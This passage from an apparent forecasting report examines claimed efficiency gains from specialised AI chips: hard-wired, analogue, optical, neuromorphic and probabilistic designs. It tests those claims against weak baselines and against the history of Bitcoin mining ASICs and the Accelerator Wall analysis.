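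NVIDIA estimates that its new GPUs combined with Groq chips can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as its previous generation of GPUs. The figure is for a model with two trillion weights generating 400 tokens per second for each user. GPUs have to work in small, inefficient batches at such speeds, so the baseline is unusually weak. Part of the gain also comes from the newer GPUs. NVIDIA also estimates that a data centre could earn up to 5 times as much per megawatt with the new GPUs alone and up to 10 times as much with Groq chips added, which implies that the Groq chips contribute a factor of two by that measure.

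Speed for single users has nonetheless become a good business. Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026) reports that Cerebras answered a 10,000-token request to the model Kimi K2.6 in 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on the developer's own service. Cerebras was 29 times faster, but this comparison doesn't account for how many users each system was serving, or at what cost.

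Another remedy is to move some of the arithmetic to the memory. Small processors inside the memory chips could get 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but Ma and Patterson expect them to be hard to use because programmers would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to communicate. The 70 GB model would need more than a thousand pieces. Logic circuits are also slower when made with a process designed for memory. Ma and Patterson prefer separate processor chips directly above or below the memory, which could get 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt. Such stacks are difficult to cool, so the processors may have to run slowly. Analogue computing in memory has different limits, such as noise.

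### Taalas's HC1

The most extreme remedy is to make the weights part of the circuit, so that the chip never has to fetch them. The Toronto company Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024. Its HC1 chip stores the weights in read-only memory, which the factory sets through the pattern of connections. Taalas hasn't published the details, but its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and do the multiplication. The chip has 53 billion transistors for 8 billion weights, or fewer than seven per weight, whereas SRAM needs about 24 transistors just to store four bits.

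The HC1 also contains some SRAM for the user's context and for small adjustment tables, which let customers fine-tune the model without changing the wiring. Putting a different model on the chip requires changing two layers of metal, and Taalas says it can deliver working cards two months after receiving the weights.

Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that Taalas's HC1 chip generated 17,000 tokens per second for one user in a test that Taalas ran itself. Cerebras manages about 2,000 with the same model and Groq about 600, according to *Taalas HC1* by kaitchup, a newsletter whose writer has worked for Taalas as a contractor. The HC1 is therefore about 8.5 times as fast as the fastest competitor. But it uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and both Bajic and the contractor acknowledge that this makes the model's answers worse. Taalas's next chip will use a standard 4-bit format.

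This speed comes from avoiding data movement rather than doing more arithmetic. Generating 17,000 tokens per second takes 272 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of an H100's 16-bit peak. But to match that speed for a single user, a GPU with 4-bit weights would have to read 68 TB per second, 20 times an H100's bandwidth.

How much energy the HC1 saves compared with a GPU depends on the GPU's batch size. A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts and, at 17,000 tokens per second per card, produces 68 tokens per joule. An H100 serving one user with 8-bit weights could read the weights about 420 times per second, producing one token each time, or 0.6 tokens per joule at full power. The HC1 is about 110 times as efficient as that. With perfect batches and no stored context, the H100's peak speed would allow 88 tokens per joule, more than the HC1. No real service reaches that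 peak, but a GPU running well-filled batches would still remove most of the 110-fold gain. The comparison would favour the HC1 more if it can process several users' tokens in different layers at once.

Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion weights each, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50. AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026 (AMD, 2026), and DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the purchase is complete. AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs, much as NVIDIA uses Groq's.

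### A hard-wired model with 120 billion weights

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for 16 chips that would together contain the entire 4-bit version of gpt-oss 120B. Nobody has manufactured the chips, so the results come from a detailed circuit layout and a simulation.

The obvious design would give every weight its own small multiplier. Liu and colleagues estimated this would need 176,000 square millimetres of silicon and more than 200 different sets of photomasks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer of a chip. The masks alone would cost $6 billion.

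Their alternative uses the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one per value, and each weight is a wire that leads its input to the region for that weight's value. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum once by its value. With inputs (4, 5, 1) and weights (3, 2, 3), the region for 3 adds 4 and 1 to get 5, and the region for 2 receives only the 5. The result is 3×5 + 2×5 = 25, the same as 3×4 + 2×5 + 3×1. A typical output in gpt-oss has 2,880 inputs, so this design replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16.

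The wires that represent the weights are all in the upper metal layers, so the 16 chips can share the masks for 60 of their 70 layers, including the most expensive ones. This cuts the cost of the masks to $65 million. Together the chips would cover 13,232 square millimetres, or about 0.013 square metres. The forum calculation, which was for a somewhat larger model with ordinary multipliers, came to 300 square metres.

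In the simulation, the system produced 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule. Liu and colleagues report that this is 5,555 times the speed and 1,047 times the energy efficiency measured on one H100.

These figures imply that the H100 produced only 45 tokens per second, which is suspiciously slow. The model uses about 5 billion weights per token. Even if each took a whole byte, an H100 could read them 670 times per second for a single user, and batching would raise the total. The simulated chips could work on 216 texts at once. With 670 tokens per second as the baseline, the speed gain falls to about 370-fold, or 23-fold per chip, and the energy gain to about 70-fold.

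Liu and colleagues' own estimate of the gain per dollar is also much more modest. Over three years, their system would produce 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar as a group of H100s if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as many if the owner replaced the chips with an updated version every year.

Hard-wiring also leaves other uses of energy in place. In the simulated chip, the circuits that hold the weights draw only 25 percent of the power. The on-chip memory for stored context draws 28 percent, the connection to external memory 20 percent and the links between chips 16 percent. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the power used by the weight circuits would improve this chip's energy efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Longer contexts would increase the share of power that hard-wiring can't reduce.

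### Etched's Sohu

Etched, a company in San Jose, originally planned to build less of the model into its chip. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* explains that Etched's chip, Sohu, was to have the transformer's matrix multiplications and the paths of its data built into the silicon. The chip would still have to read the weights from memory, but this would let it run any transformer.

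Liu and colleagues estimate that chips like Groq's, Cerebras's and Sohu are 4 to 20 times as energy-efficient as conventional processors. The figure for Sohu must have been a projection, because Etched (2026) did not announce a working chip until June 2026. By then its systems were also running Mamba, a network that isn't a transformer. In July, Etched described its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and told customers they didn't need to bet on a single model design. The company now emphasises low-voltage circuits and a mixture of SRAM and stacked memory that a whole cluster shares.

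Etched delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026 and was valued at $21 billion a month later. When it announced the delivery, Etched claimed the best throughput and latency available but gave no speed, energy figure or baseline, so a forecaster can't derive a gain from the announcement. The company's change of strategy suggests that customers value flexibility, even if it makes chips somewhat less efficient.

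### The hardware lottery

A hard-wired chip becomes less useful when a better model appears, because its owner has to order a new chip to run it, while a GPU can load the new model the same day. The HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already a year and a half old when Taalas presented the chip, and Bajic conceded that it was not a leading model. Hard-wired chips also can't be used for ordinary training, which changes the weights at every step.

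Chips that fix only the type of network can stay useful for longer than chips that fix a single model, but they can also influence which types researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas in computing often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Deep networks became practical about two decades later, with GPUs. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

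Hooker worries that specialised chips make unusual ideas even more expensive to test. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that was difficult to train because chips built for standard networks handled its operations poorly. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with running models. When a model contains an operation that a fixed chip doesn't support, another processor has to do it, and moving the data back and forth can cancel the savings.

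If Hooker is right, a large gain from hardware specialised for today's methods would not carry over to an algorithm for general intelligence that worked differently, and the hardware might even delay the discovery of such an algorithm.

The usual reply is that transformers have dominated language models for longer than the three years that Hooker says a new chip must stay useful to pay off. She also calls matrix multiplication a safe target. But this stability is weak evidence that transformers are the best possible method, since they may have lasted partly because GPUs and TPUs suit them. Their details have also kept changing, with mixtures of experts, longer contexts and shorter number formats. A chip for matrix multiplication still works after all these changes, but one that fixes every step of a 2020 transformer would not. A chip with fixed weights becomes outdated even if the type of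 network never changes.

### When a hard-wired chip pays for itself

Liu and colleagues estimate that designing their chips and preparing them for production would cost $184 million, and that a later version with new weights would cost $44.3 million. If a company pays $10 million a month to run a model on GPUs, and hard-wired chips would do the same work for $1 million a month, including the cost of making them, the company would save $9 million a month. Those savings would cover the cost of the first design after about 20 months of use and the cost of an updated version after about 5.

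If the company replaces the model after a year and the chips take two months to arrive, it can use them for only ten months. It would save $90 million, which covers an update but not a first design. To break even on the first design in those ten months, it would have to be spending at least $20 million a month on GPUs.

The next table shows the gain left after design costs, assuming the chips cost a tenth as much to make and run.

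| Monthly GPU bill | Months of use | Gain, first design | Gain, new weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| $10 million | 34 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| $100 million | 10 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| $100 million | 34 | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Only a model with a very large number of users over several years would get nearly all of the tenfold gain. Taalas's costs may be lower, since it changes only two layers of the chip for each model. One of its executives told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it. The magazine argues that models now stay in use for longer, partly because users become attached to them. However, the table leaves out the GPUs' usefulness after the model is retired. They can run its successor, while the hard-wired chips are useful only if someone still wants the old model.

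## Analogue, brain-inspired, optical and probabilistic hardware

Some of the largest projected gains come from abandoning ordinary digital logic. In 1990 the engineer Carver Mead argued in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* that analogue circuits modelled on nerves could cut energy use by several orders of magnitude. An analogue circuit represents a number by the size of a voltage or current. The current through a transistor varies smoothly with its control voltage, so a few transistors can do a rough multiplication. A digital multiplier needs far more because it uses each transistor only as a switch.

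*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives current figures for this argument. Switching one advanced transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (millionths of a picojoule). A digital multiply-add takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone, because it involves thousands of switches. If a few movements of charge could replace these switches, an operation might take 0.001 to 0.1 picojoules.

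That is 100 to 10,000 times less than the 10 to 100 picojoules that Mamaluy and colleagues give for complete AI systems, but only 3.5 to 350 times less than the H100's 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation at peak speed.

Much of the hardware now called neuromorphic (Mead's term for circuits modelled on nerves) is digital. Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole copy some of the brain's organisation but use ordinary transistors as switches. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that digital neuromorphic chips have the same physical limits as other digital chips, so any savings must come from doing less work or moving less data.

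### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

The most direct way to do matrix multiplication in analogue hardware is with a grid of adjustable resistors. Each input has a horizontal wire, each output has a vertical wire, and a resistor joins them at every crossing. A resistor passes a current equal to the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The conductances represent the weights.

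To multiply the row (2, 1) by the list (4, 5), the circuit applies 4 and 5 units of voltage to two input wires. The resistors with conductances 2 and 1 pass currents of 8 and 5, which add up to 13 on the shared output wire. The other columns produce their results at the same time, and the weights stay in the grid. To represent a negative weight, the circuit uses two resistors and subtracts one current from the other.

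The result is only approximate. Averaging four repetitions halves random noise, so gaining one bit of precision this way takes four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 would take 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 times the energy, enough to cancel most of the projected gains. Repetition doesn't correct a resistor with the wrong conductance, because the error is the same each time. Wires also have resistance, so cells far from the input receive less voltage than they should.

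### When conversion costs more than multiplication

The rest of the computer is usually digital, so a converter has to turn each input into a voltage and each output current back into bits. Suppose an analogue multiply-add takes 0.001 picojoules, an input conversion 1 picojoule and an output conversion 5. The H100 takes about 0.7 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-add, so the analogue grid would be about 700 times as efficient if no conversion were needed. The table shows the energy for one pass through the grid, in nanojoules (thousands of picojoules).

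| Grid | Digital | Analogue multiplication | Conversion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 7 |
| 256 × 256 | 46 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 29 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 734 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 102 |

In the middle row, conversion takes 96 percent of the analogue chip's energy, so cutting the energy used for multiplication tenfold would hardly change the total. Larger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the grid's width while the number of conversions grows only in proportion to the width. But they also have longer wires and larger errors.

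The comparison still overstates the analogue chip's advantage, because the H100's figure includes the power for its memory and control circuits and the analogue chip's figure does not. If the analogue chip's supporting circuits used a tenth of the GPU's total energy, the gain for the middle grid would fall from 29-fold to about 7-fold.

### Attention in analogue memory

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit designed to avoid most of the conversions. It performs attention, the step in which a language model compares a new token with the stored keys and values of earlier ones. The team tested the design on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights.

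The circuit stores each key and value as one of eight voltages on a capacitor. The new token's numbers arrive as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds. During a pulse, each capacitor's cell passes a current that depends on the stored voltage, so the total charge is roughly the pulse length times the stored number. The charges from many cells add up on a shared wire. A small circuit turns each positive total into a new pulse, which goes directly to a second grid that holds the values. A counter converts the results to digital numbers only after this second multiplication.

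Leroux and colleagues report that the circuit uses 90,000 times less energy than NVIDIA's RTX 4090 GPU and is 300 times as fast. They measured the GPU but simulated the circuit, and the comparison covers only attention. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, put the energy gain at four orders of magnitude, whereas Leroux's figure is almost five. They also warn that digitising the attention scores can cancel the analogue advantage.

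The design uses 6.1 nanojoules per token for each of the twelve attention heads that work in parallel in a GPT-2 layer. Digital control and routing use 4 nanojoules, the two grids and their pulse circuits use 1.8, and the converters that write new keys and values use 0.33. Even if the grids and pulse circuits used no energy, the design would be only about 1.4 times as efficient.

Much of the 90,000-fold gain comes from how inefficiently the GPU ran. With a window of 1,024 tokens and 64 numbers per key or value, an attention head does about 131,000 multiply-adds per token. The analogue circuit uses about 0.047 picojoules per multiply-add, and the GPU about 4,200. By Ma and Patterson's figure for high-bandwidth memory, reading a one-byte number and multiplying it should take about 25 picojoules. The GPU was probably so inefficient because the task was too small to keep it busy. Compared with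 a fully used GPU, the gain would be roughly 530-fold.

This gain also applies only to attention, which accounts for about 13 percent of GPT-2's multiply-adds at this text length. If energy is proportional to multiply-adds, eliminating all of attention's energy use would make the whole model only 1.15 times as efficient. The benefit could be larger for long texts. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving 64 users with 10,000-token contexts, the stored contexts make up 60 percent of the data the chip reads, so eliminating those reads could improve memory efficiency 2.5-fold.

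The capacitors also leak. The simulated silicon cells lose most of their charge in about 5 milliseconds, and the accuracy tests assume that the model takes less than a microsecond per token. Even at the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second, filling the window would take 60 milliseconds, and the charge storing the oldest tokens would have mostly leaked away by then. Cells made from other semiconductors can hold their charge for seconds, but they are less mature.

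### Multiplying with light

An optical multiplier represents each input as the brightness of a beam. Each beam passes through a filter that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the weight. A lens gathers the beams for one output onto a detector, whose current is proportional to their total brightness. With brightnesses of 4 and 5 and filters that transmit a half and a fifth, the detector receives 2 + 1 = 3 units of light. Beams can cross without disturbing each other, and the light doesn't have to charge a wire.

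The multiplication itself can use very little energy, but the machine also has to power the light sources, set the filters and read the detectors. Conversion therefore limits optical hardware just as it limits resistor grids.

Microsoft's analogue optical computer, which its researchers presented in 2025, needs fewer conversions between analogue and digital signals because it feeds the detectors' signals back to the light sources without digitising them. The light passes through the same filters repeatedly until the values settle, and the machine digitises only the final result. In the example of the 256 × 256 grid, sharing one set of conversions among 20 passes would raise the gain from 29-fold to about 320-fold, not counting supporting circuits. However, this works only for algorithms that reuse the same weights. Most language models use different weights in every layer, so they would need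 either separate optics for each layer or new filter settings between layers.

### Neurons that send signals only when something changes

A third approach is to skip work that would not affect the result. In an event-driven chip, each artificial neuron keeps a running value in memory beside its circuits. When the value passes a threshold, the neuron sends a message to the neurons connected to it, which add the corresponding weights to their own values. A neuron that stays below its threshold sends no message, so the chip does not read or add the weights of its outgoing connections. If only a fifth of the neurons are active, the work falls by up to a factor of five.

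Richter, Lin and colleagues note in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) that GPUs have difficulty using this saving because the silent neurons, like the zeros between layers, follow no fixed pattern.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip can hold up to a million neurons and 120 million connections. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a language model with 370 million weights. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so additions and subtractions replace multiplications in the model's matrix operations. The language-model estimates below come from a preliminary implementation. The other results for Loihi chips are from *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), *All On-Board* (2026) and *Neuromorphic computing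 for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025). A gain below 1 means Loihi used more energy than the hardware it was compared with.

| Task | Baseline | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a worm's nervous system | Standard simulation software on a small NVIDIA computer | 950 to 2,200 |
| Learning to balance a pole | Intel CPU | Over 1,000 |
| Writing text for one user | Same language model on an H100 | 25 |
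| Writing text for one user | Similar-sized models on a small NVIDIA computer | About 2 |
| Detecting faults in metal printing | GPU, estimated | 0.7 |
| Reading a 16,000-token text | Same language model on an H100 | 0.24 |

The thousandfold gains come from small tasks with weak baselines. When the same language model runs on Loihi 2 and a second chip, Loihi 2 has a 25-fold advantage in writing text but a fourfold disadvantage in reading a long text.

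Even the 25-fold gain depends on an inefficient baseline. The H100 produced only about 13 tokens per second, although its memory is fast enough to read all the weights, at 16 bits each, about 4,500 times per second. At that speed and full power, it would use 0.16 joules per token, less than Loihi 2's 0.4. Software rarely gets close to this limit with such a small model, but better software would remove at least part of the gap.

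The more efficient system, Loihi 2, would also give users worse answers. Its model averaged about 40 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 51 percent for Qwen2, one of the models on the small NVIDIA computer. Qwen2's better training probably explains much of this difference.

Richter and colleagues later trained the same Loihi model to keep more of its neurons silent. This eliminated 80 percent of the multiply-adds and lowered the average test score from 41.9 to 39.7 percent. They project that the model would use 5.4 times less energy when generating text, because it does less arithmetic and sends fewer messages between chips, but they haven't run the new version on the chip.

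Their largest projected gains over Qwen2 on the small NVIDIA computer, 37-fold in speed and 16-fold in energy, are for reading texts of only 500 tokens, which are too short to use the GPU fully. At 8,000 tokens, their figures give gains of only 6-fold in speed and 4-fold in energy.

NorthPole sends ordinary numbers rather than spikes, but it also keeps memory next to its arithmetic units. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts its energy efficiency at up to five times an H100's on image recognition. This comparison is one of the more useful ones for forecasting because the baseline is a modern GPU. It doesn't show that large language models would see the same gain, since their weights take up far more memory.

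### Drawing random samples from thermal noise

Probabilistic hardware computes with random thermal motion, whereas digital chips use enough energy to keep that motion from flipping bits. According to *Nonlinear thermodynamic computing out of equilibrium* (2024), probabilistic circuits work at energies up to about ten times *kT*, a measure of the energy of thermal motion, while ordinary logic uses more than a thousand times *kT*. This difference alone could reduce the basic device's energy use by a factor of 100.

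The start-up Extropic plans to use this effect to generate images. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a chip whose inputs define a probability distribution and whose outputs are random samples from it. In the design by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, each cell contains a noisy transistor circuit that wanders between 0 and 1. A control voltage sets how often it is 1:

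probability of 1 = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>)

Here *s* is the weighted influence of the neighbouring cells plus a fixed bias. If *s* is 0, the cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *s* is 2, it is 1 about 88 percent of the time. The chip updates half the cells, then the other half, and repeats this until the grid settles into a typical pattern.

A single grid trained on very different images can take an extremely long time to move from one kind to another, because the patterns in between are very unlikely. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore use up to eight grids in sequence. The first starts from random dots, and each later one removes some of the remaining noise. Each grid has 4,900 cells, most with 12 neighbours, and goes through 250 rounds of updates.

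They estimate that this design would use about 10,000 times less energy per image than a GPU. The test images were small black-and-white pictures of clothing. Only the random-bit circuit exists as hardware, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. That circuit accounts for about a quarter of the estimated energy use, and the rest of the estimate is based on models of the other circuits.

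By these models, eight grids would use about 13 nanojoules per image. A conventional network with similar image quality used 150 microjoules on an A100, about 12,000 times as much. The next table shows how this gain shrinks under assumptions less favourable to the new chip.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Measured energy of the A100 | 12,000 |
| A100 at peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 3,100 |
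| A100 at peak speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication | 200 |
| The same, if the new chip uses three times the modelled energy | 65 |

A small network would not reach the A100's peak, so a fair figure probably lies between the extremes. But the last assumption is realistic, since Jelinčič and colleagues say their model almost certainly underestimates the energy of a complete device. They usually find that it agrees with more detailed designs only to within a factor of ten.

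For small colour photographs, the researchers had to add a conventional neural network to turn the grid's binary patterns into images. This network was about a tenth the size of one that does the whole job, so the combined system's energy advantage was only about tenfold. The conventional network now limits the gain, however little energy the random circuits use.

A similar decline with problem size appears in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), which compares two probabilistic machines with GPUs at finding low-energy arrangements of random bits. The smaller machine used over 50 times less energy than the GPU. The larger one, on a problem with 20 times as many bits, used only 3.6 to 5.1 times less. Part of the difference may come from the machines' designs, but extrapolating from the first result would have overestimated the second by a factor of ten or more.

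The largest savings are only theoretical. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) gives a saving of about ten-million-fold for image generation and describes the remaining work as engineering. That work includes the wiring, control and conversion that reduced the other gains. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that wiring uses up to about half of a modern digital chip's energy. At the upper end of that estimate, new devices that used no energy but needed the same wiring would only halve the chip's energy use.

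### Algorithms designed for the device

Defenders of these approaches reply that tests with existing networks are unfair. Jelinčič and colleagues cite Hooker's "hardware lottery" and argue that researchers designed language models for GPUs and that other chips might have led to more efficient algorithms.

They can also point out that networks learn to tolerate imperfect hardware. When Leroux and colleagues first transferred an adapted version of GPT-2 to their uneven analogue cells, its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, was 1,757. Adjusting the scale of the signals in each layer reduced this to 21. After further training, the model came close to the original on most tests, though it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 27.9 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent for the original.

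Rager and Webster describe a more general method called physics-aware training. The physical device processes the examples, while a digital computer works out how to adjust the device's settings. The network therefore learns to work with the device's actual behaviour, including its flaws. Noise can be useful for sampling. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) presents a working machine that relies on random fluctuations to produce its results.

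These replies are convincing about moderate noise but less convincing about the size of the gain, because hardware that tolerates errors still uses energy for control, wiring and conversion. A different algorithm might avoid this energy use, but nobody has yet shown one that matches large language models on such hardware. Jelinčič and colleagues themselves call it naive to expect a grid with convenient wiring to model arbitrarily complex data.

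They expect future systems to combine probabilistic chips with conventional ones. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes such a system, in which a GPU runs the neural network and a probabilistic chip draws the samples. By Amdahl's law, the GPU's share of the energy would limit the system's gain. Until someone demonstrates a thousandfold gain on a task as broad as language, a forecaster should assume that such a gain depends on a new algorithm as well as a new chip.

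## Testing a projection against past cases of specialised hardware

A forecaster can compare the projected gain from an unbuilt chip with the gains from earlier specialised chips. Many of those chips had newer transistors as well as better designs, so the comparison has to separate the gains from each. Bitcoin mining is a useful starting point because few tasks have gained as much from specialised hardware.

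### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public record of payments. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to the record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. A miner combines data about the block with a trial number and puts the result through a function called SHA-256 twice, which produces an unpredictable number called a hash. The miner wins if the hash is below a set limit, and otherwise tries another number. Each attempt takes a few thousand operations, according to computer scientist Michael Taylor's history of mining hardware (2017).

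SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of additions, logic operations and rotations on 32-bit numbers. A rotation moves the bits a fixed number of places, and those that drop off one end reappear at the other. A CPU needs instructions for all these steps, and a GPU follows similar instructions for many trial numbers at once. On an FPGA or an ASIC, each round can have its own circuit, in which a rotation needs no gates, only wires to different positions. Trial numbers then move through the chip as on an assembly line, and one attempt finishes at every clock tick.

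The table shows how many hashes each kind of hardware computes per joule. The last row comes from Bitdeer (2026), a maker of mining machines, and the others come from Taylor. He gives no power figure for the CPU, so the table uses the chip's rating of 130 watts.

| Hardware | Process (nanometres) | Million hashes per second | Watts | Million hashes per joule | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
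| CPU (Intel i7-990X) | 32 | 33 | 130 | 0.25 | |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | 28 | 675 | 200 | 3.4 | 13 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 45 | 860 | 39 | 22 | 6.5 |
| Early ASIC (2013) | 130 | 330 | 2.5 | 132 | 6 |
| Efficient 28-nanometre ASICs | 28 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1,430 | 11 |
| Antminer S9 | 16 | 13.5 million | 1,323 | 10,200 | 7 |
| SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro (2026) | Not disclosed | 886 million | 8,373 | 106,000 | 10 |

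The total gain is about 420,000-fold. The changes from CPU to GPU to FPGA to ASIC contributed a factor of about 520, and later improvements to ASICs a factor of about 800. But the early ASIC had much older transistors than the CPU, so the factor of 520 understates the gain from design. Comparing the GPU with the efficient 28-nanometre ASICs is fairer, since the GPU also used a 28-nanometre process. Those ASICs were about 420 times as efficient as the GPU and about 5,600 times as efficient as the CPU, whose transistors were only slightly larger.

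The GPU's figure is uncertain by a factor of about two because Taylor's numbers imply different values for its power. He gives 200 watts in one comparison and 300 watts for each GPU in a mining rig. His estimate that the best 16-nanometre miners were 8,000 times as efficient as GPUs implies almost 400 watts.

The gain per dollar was also large. The GPU cost $450 and provided 1.5 million hashes per second per dollar. The FPGA board provided only 0.8 million per dollar, but miners bought such boards to save electricity. The Antminer S9 cost $2,100 and provided 6.4 billion hashes per second per dollar, about 4,300 times as many as the GPU.

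Bitcoin mining suits specialised hardware unusually well. The function being computed stays the same, so a new algorithm can't make the chip useless. Mining needs hardly any memory, and the attempts are independent, like the cell updates within one tick of the CAM-Brain Machine. Better efficiency also earns money directly. Taylor calculates that a machine earned 57 percent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, because newer machines kept increasing the competition. Manufacturers therefore hurried to release better chips, and by 2017 there had been more than 37 ASIC projects. Neural networks need far more memory and change more often, so a forecaster should treat mining as close to the best case.

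### Separating design from transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, developed a method for dividing a chip's improvement into two parts:

total gain = gain from transistors × gain from design

"The Accelerator Wall" (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) measures the total gain on the task itself, for example in hashes per second. To estimate the gain from transistors, it uses a model built from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit to estimate how much work its transistors could do. Dividing the total gain by the estimated gain from transistors gives the gain from design.

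Suppose a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one. If it has four times as many transistors and each switches twice as fast, the transistors account for a factor of eight, which leaves a factor of only 1.25 from improvements in the design.

A large modern chip can't run all its transistors at full speed without overheating, so power limits how much work it can do. Under the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process could do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a 25-square-millimetre chip on a 45-nanometre process. A limit of 800 watts reduces this to about 300 times.

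The gain from design includes improvements in software, algorithms and circuits, but not the use of extra transistors for more parallel units, since the model already assumes that designers will find a use for those transistors.

### Results for mining, video, graphics and neural networks

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to four fields. The table gives their results for speed, which for mining means hashes per second per unit of silicon area.

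| Task | Hardware | Total gain | Gain from design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | ASICs, 130 to 16 nanometres | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video decoding | ASICs, 180 to 28 nanometres | 64 | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Graphics in video games | GPUs, 65 to 16 nanometres | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Image recognition (AlexNet) | FPGAs, 28 to 20 nanometres | 24 | Up to 6 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | FPGAs, 28 to 20 nanometres | 9 | Up to 6 |

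Mining ASICs improved 510-fold in less than four years, but almost all of this came from moving quickly through manufacturing processes that other chips already used. The large gain from design had come earlier. The best ASICs did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an old AMD CPU and about 600 times as much as the first ASICs, so the first ASICs must have done about 1,000 times as much as the CPU.

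Later designers had little left to improve because SHA-256 is a fixed function. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention only one notable algorithmic advance, ASICBoost, which gave a one-time saving of 20 percent. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest but used them less effectively.

Neural networks were different because the field was young. Researchers were still finding better ways to arrange the data and reduce the number of multiplications, so designs improved up to sixfold within a few years. Even there, the fastest FPGA designs were not the ones that made the best use of their transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the gains to level off as the field matured. They explain on the blog Computer Architecture Today that a task has a limited number of good hardware designs, and that engineers can't gain from the same improvement twice.

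An extreme example shows why the options run out. The most specialised circuit possible would look up every answer in a table. The table needs 256 entries to multiply two 4-bit numbers. For two 16-bit numbers, it needs 4.3 billion entries, or about 17 GB of memory, which is far more expensive than a multiplier.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated specialised chips for 16 tasks, including encryption, sorting and matrix multiplication, on manufacturing processes from 45 to 5 nanometres. Parallel units contributed most to speed, and better transistors contributed most to energy efficiency. Both gains depend on progress in manufacturing, since parallel units need more transistors.

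The method is less reliable for AI because it counts shorter numbers as better design, and mining, video and graphics offered little opportunity to use them. In Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's progress, shorter numbers account for a factor of 32, much larger than any later gain from design in the table.

### The 5-nanometre forecast

Fuchs and Wentzlaff then estimated how much further the hardware in each field could improve. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last manufacturing process, in line with industry projections at the time. They gave a range for each field. The lower end applies if better transistors bring diminishing returns, and the upper end applies if the returns don't diminish.

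| Task | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |
| Video decoding | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
| Graphics | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |

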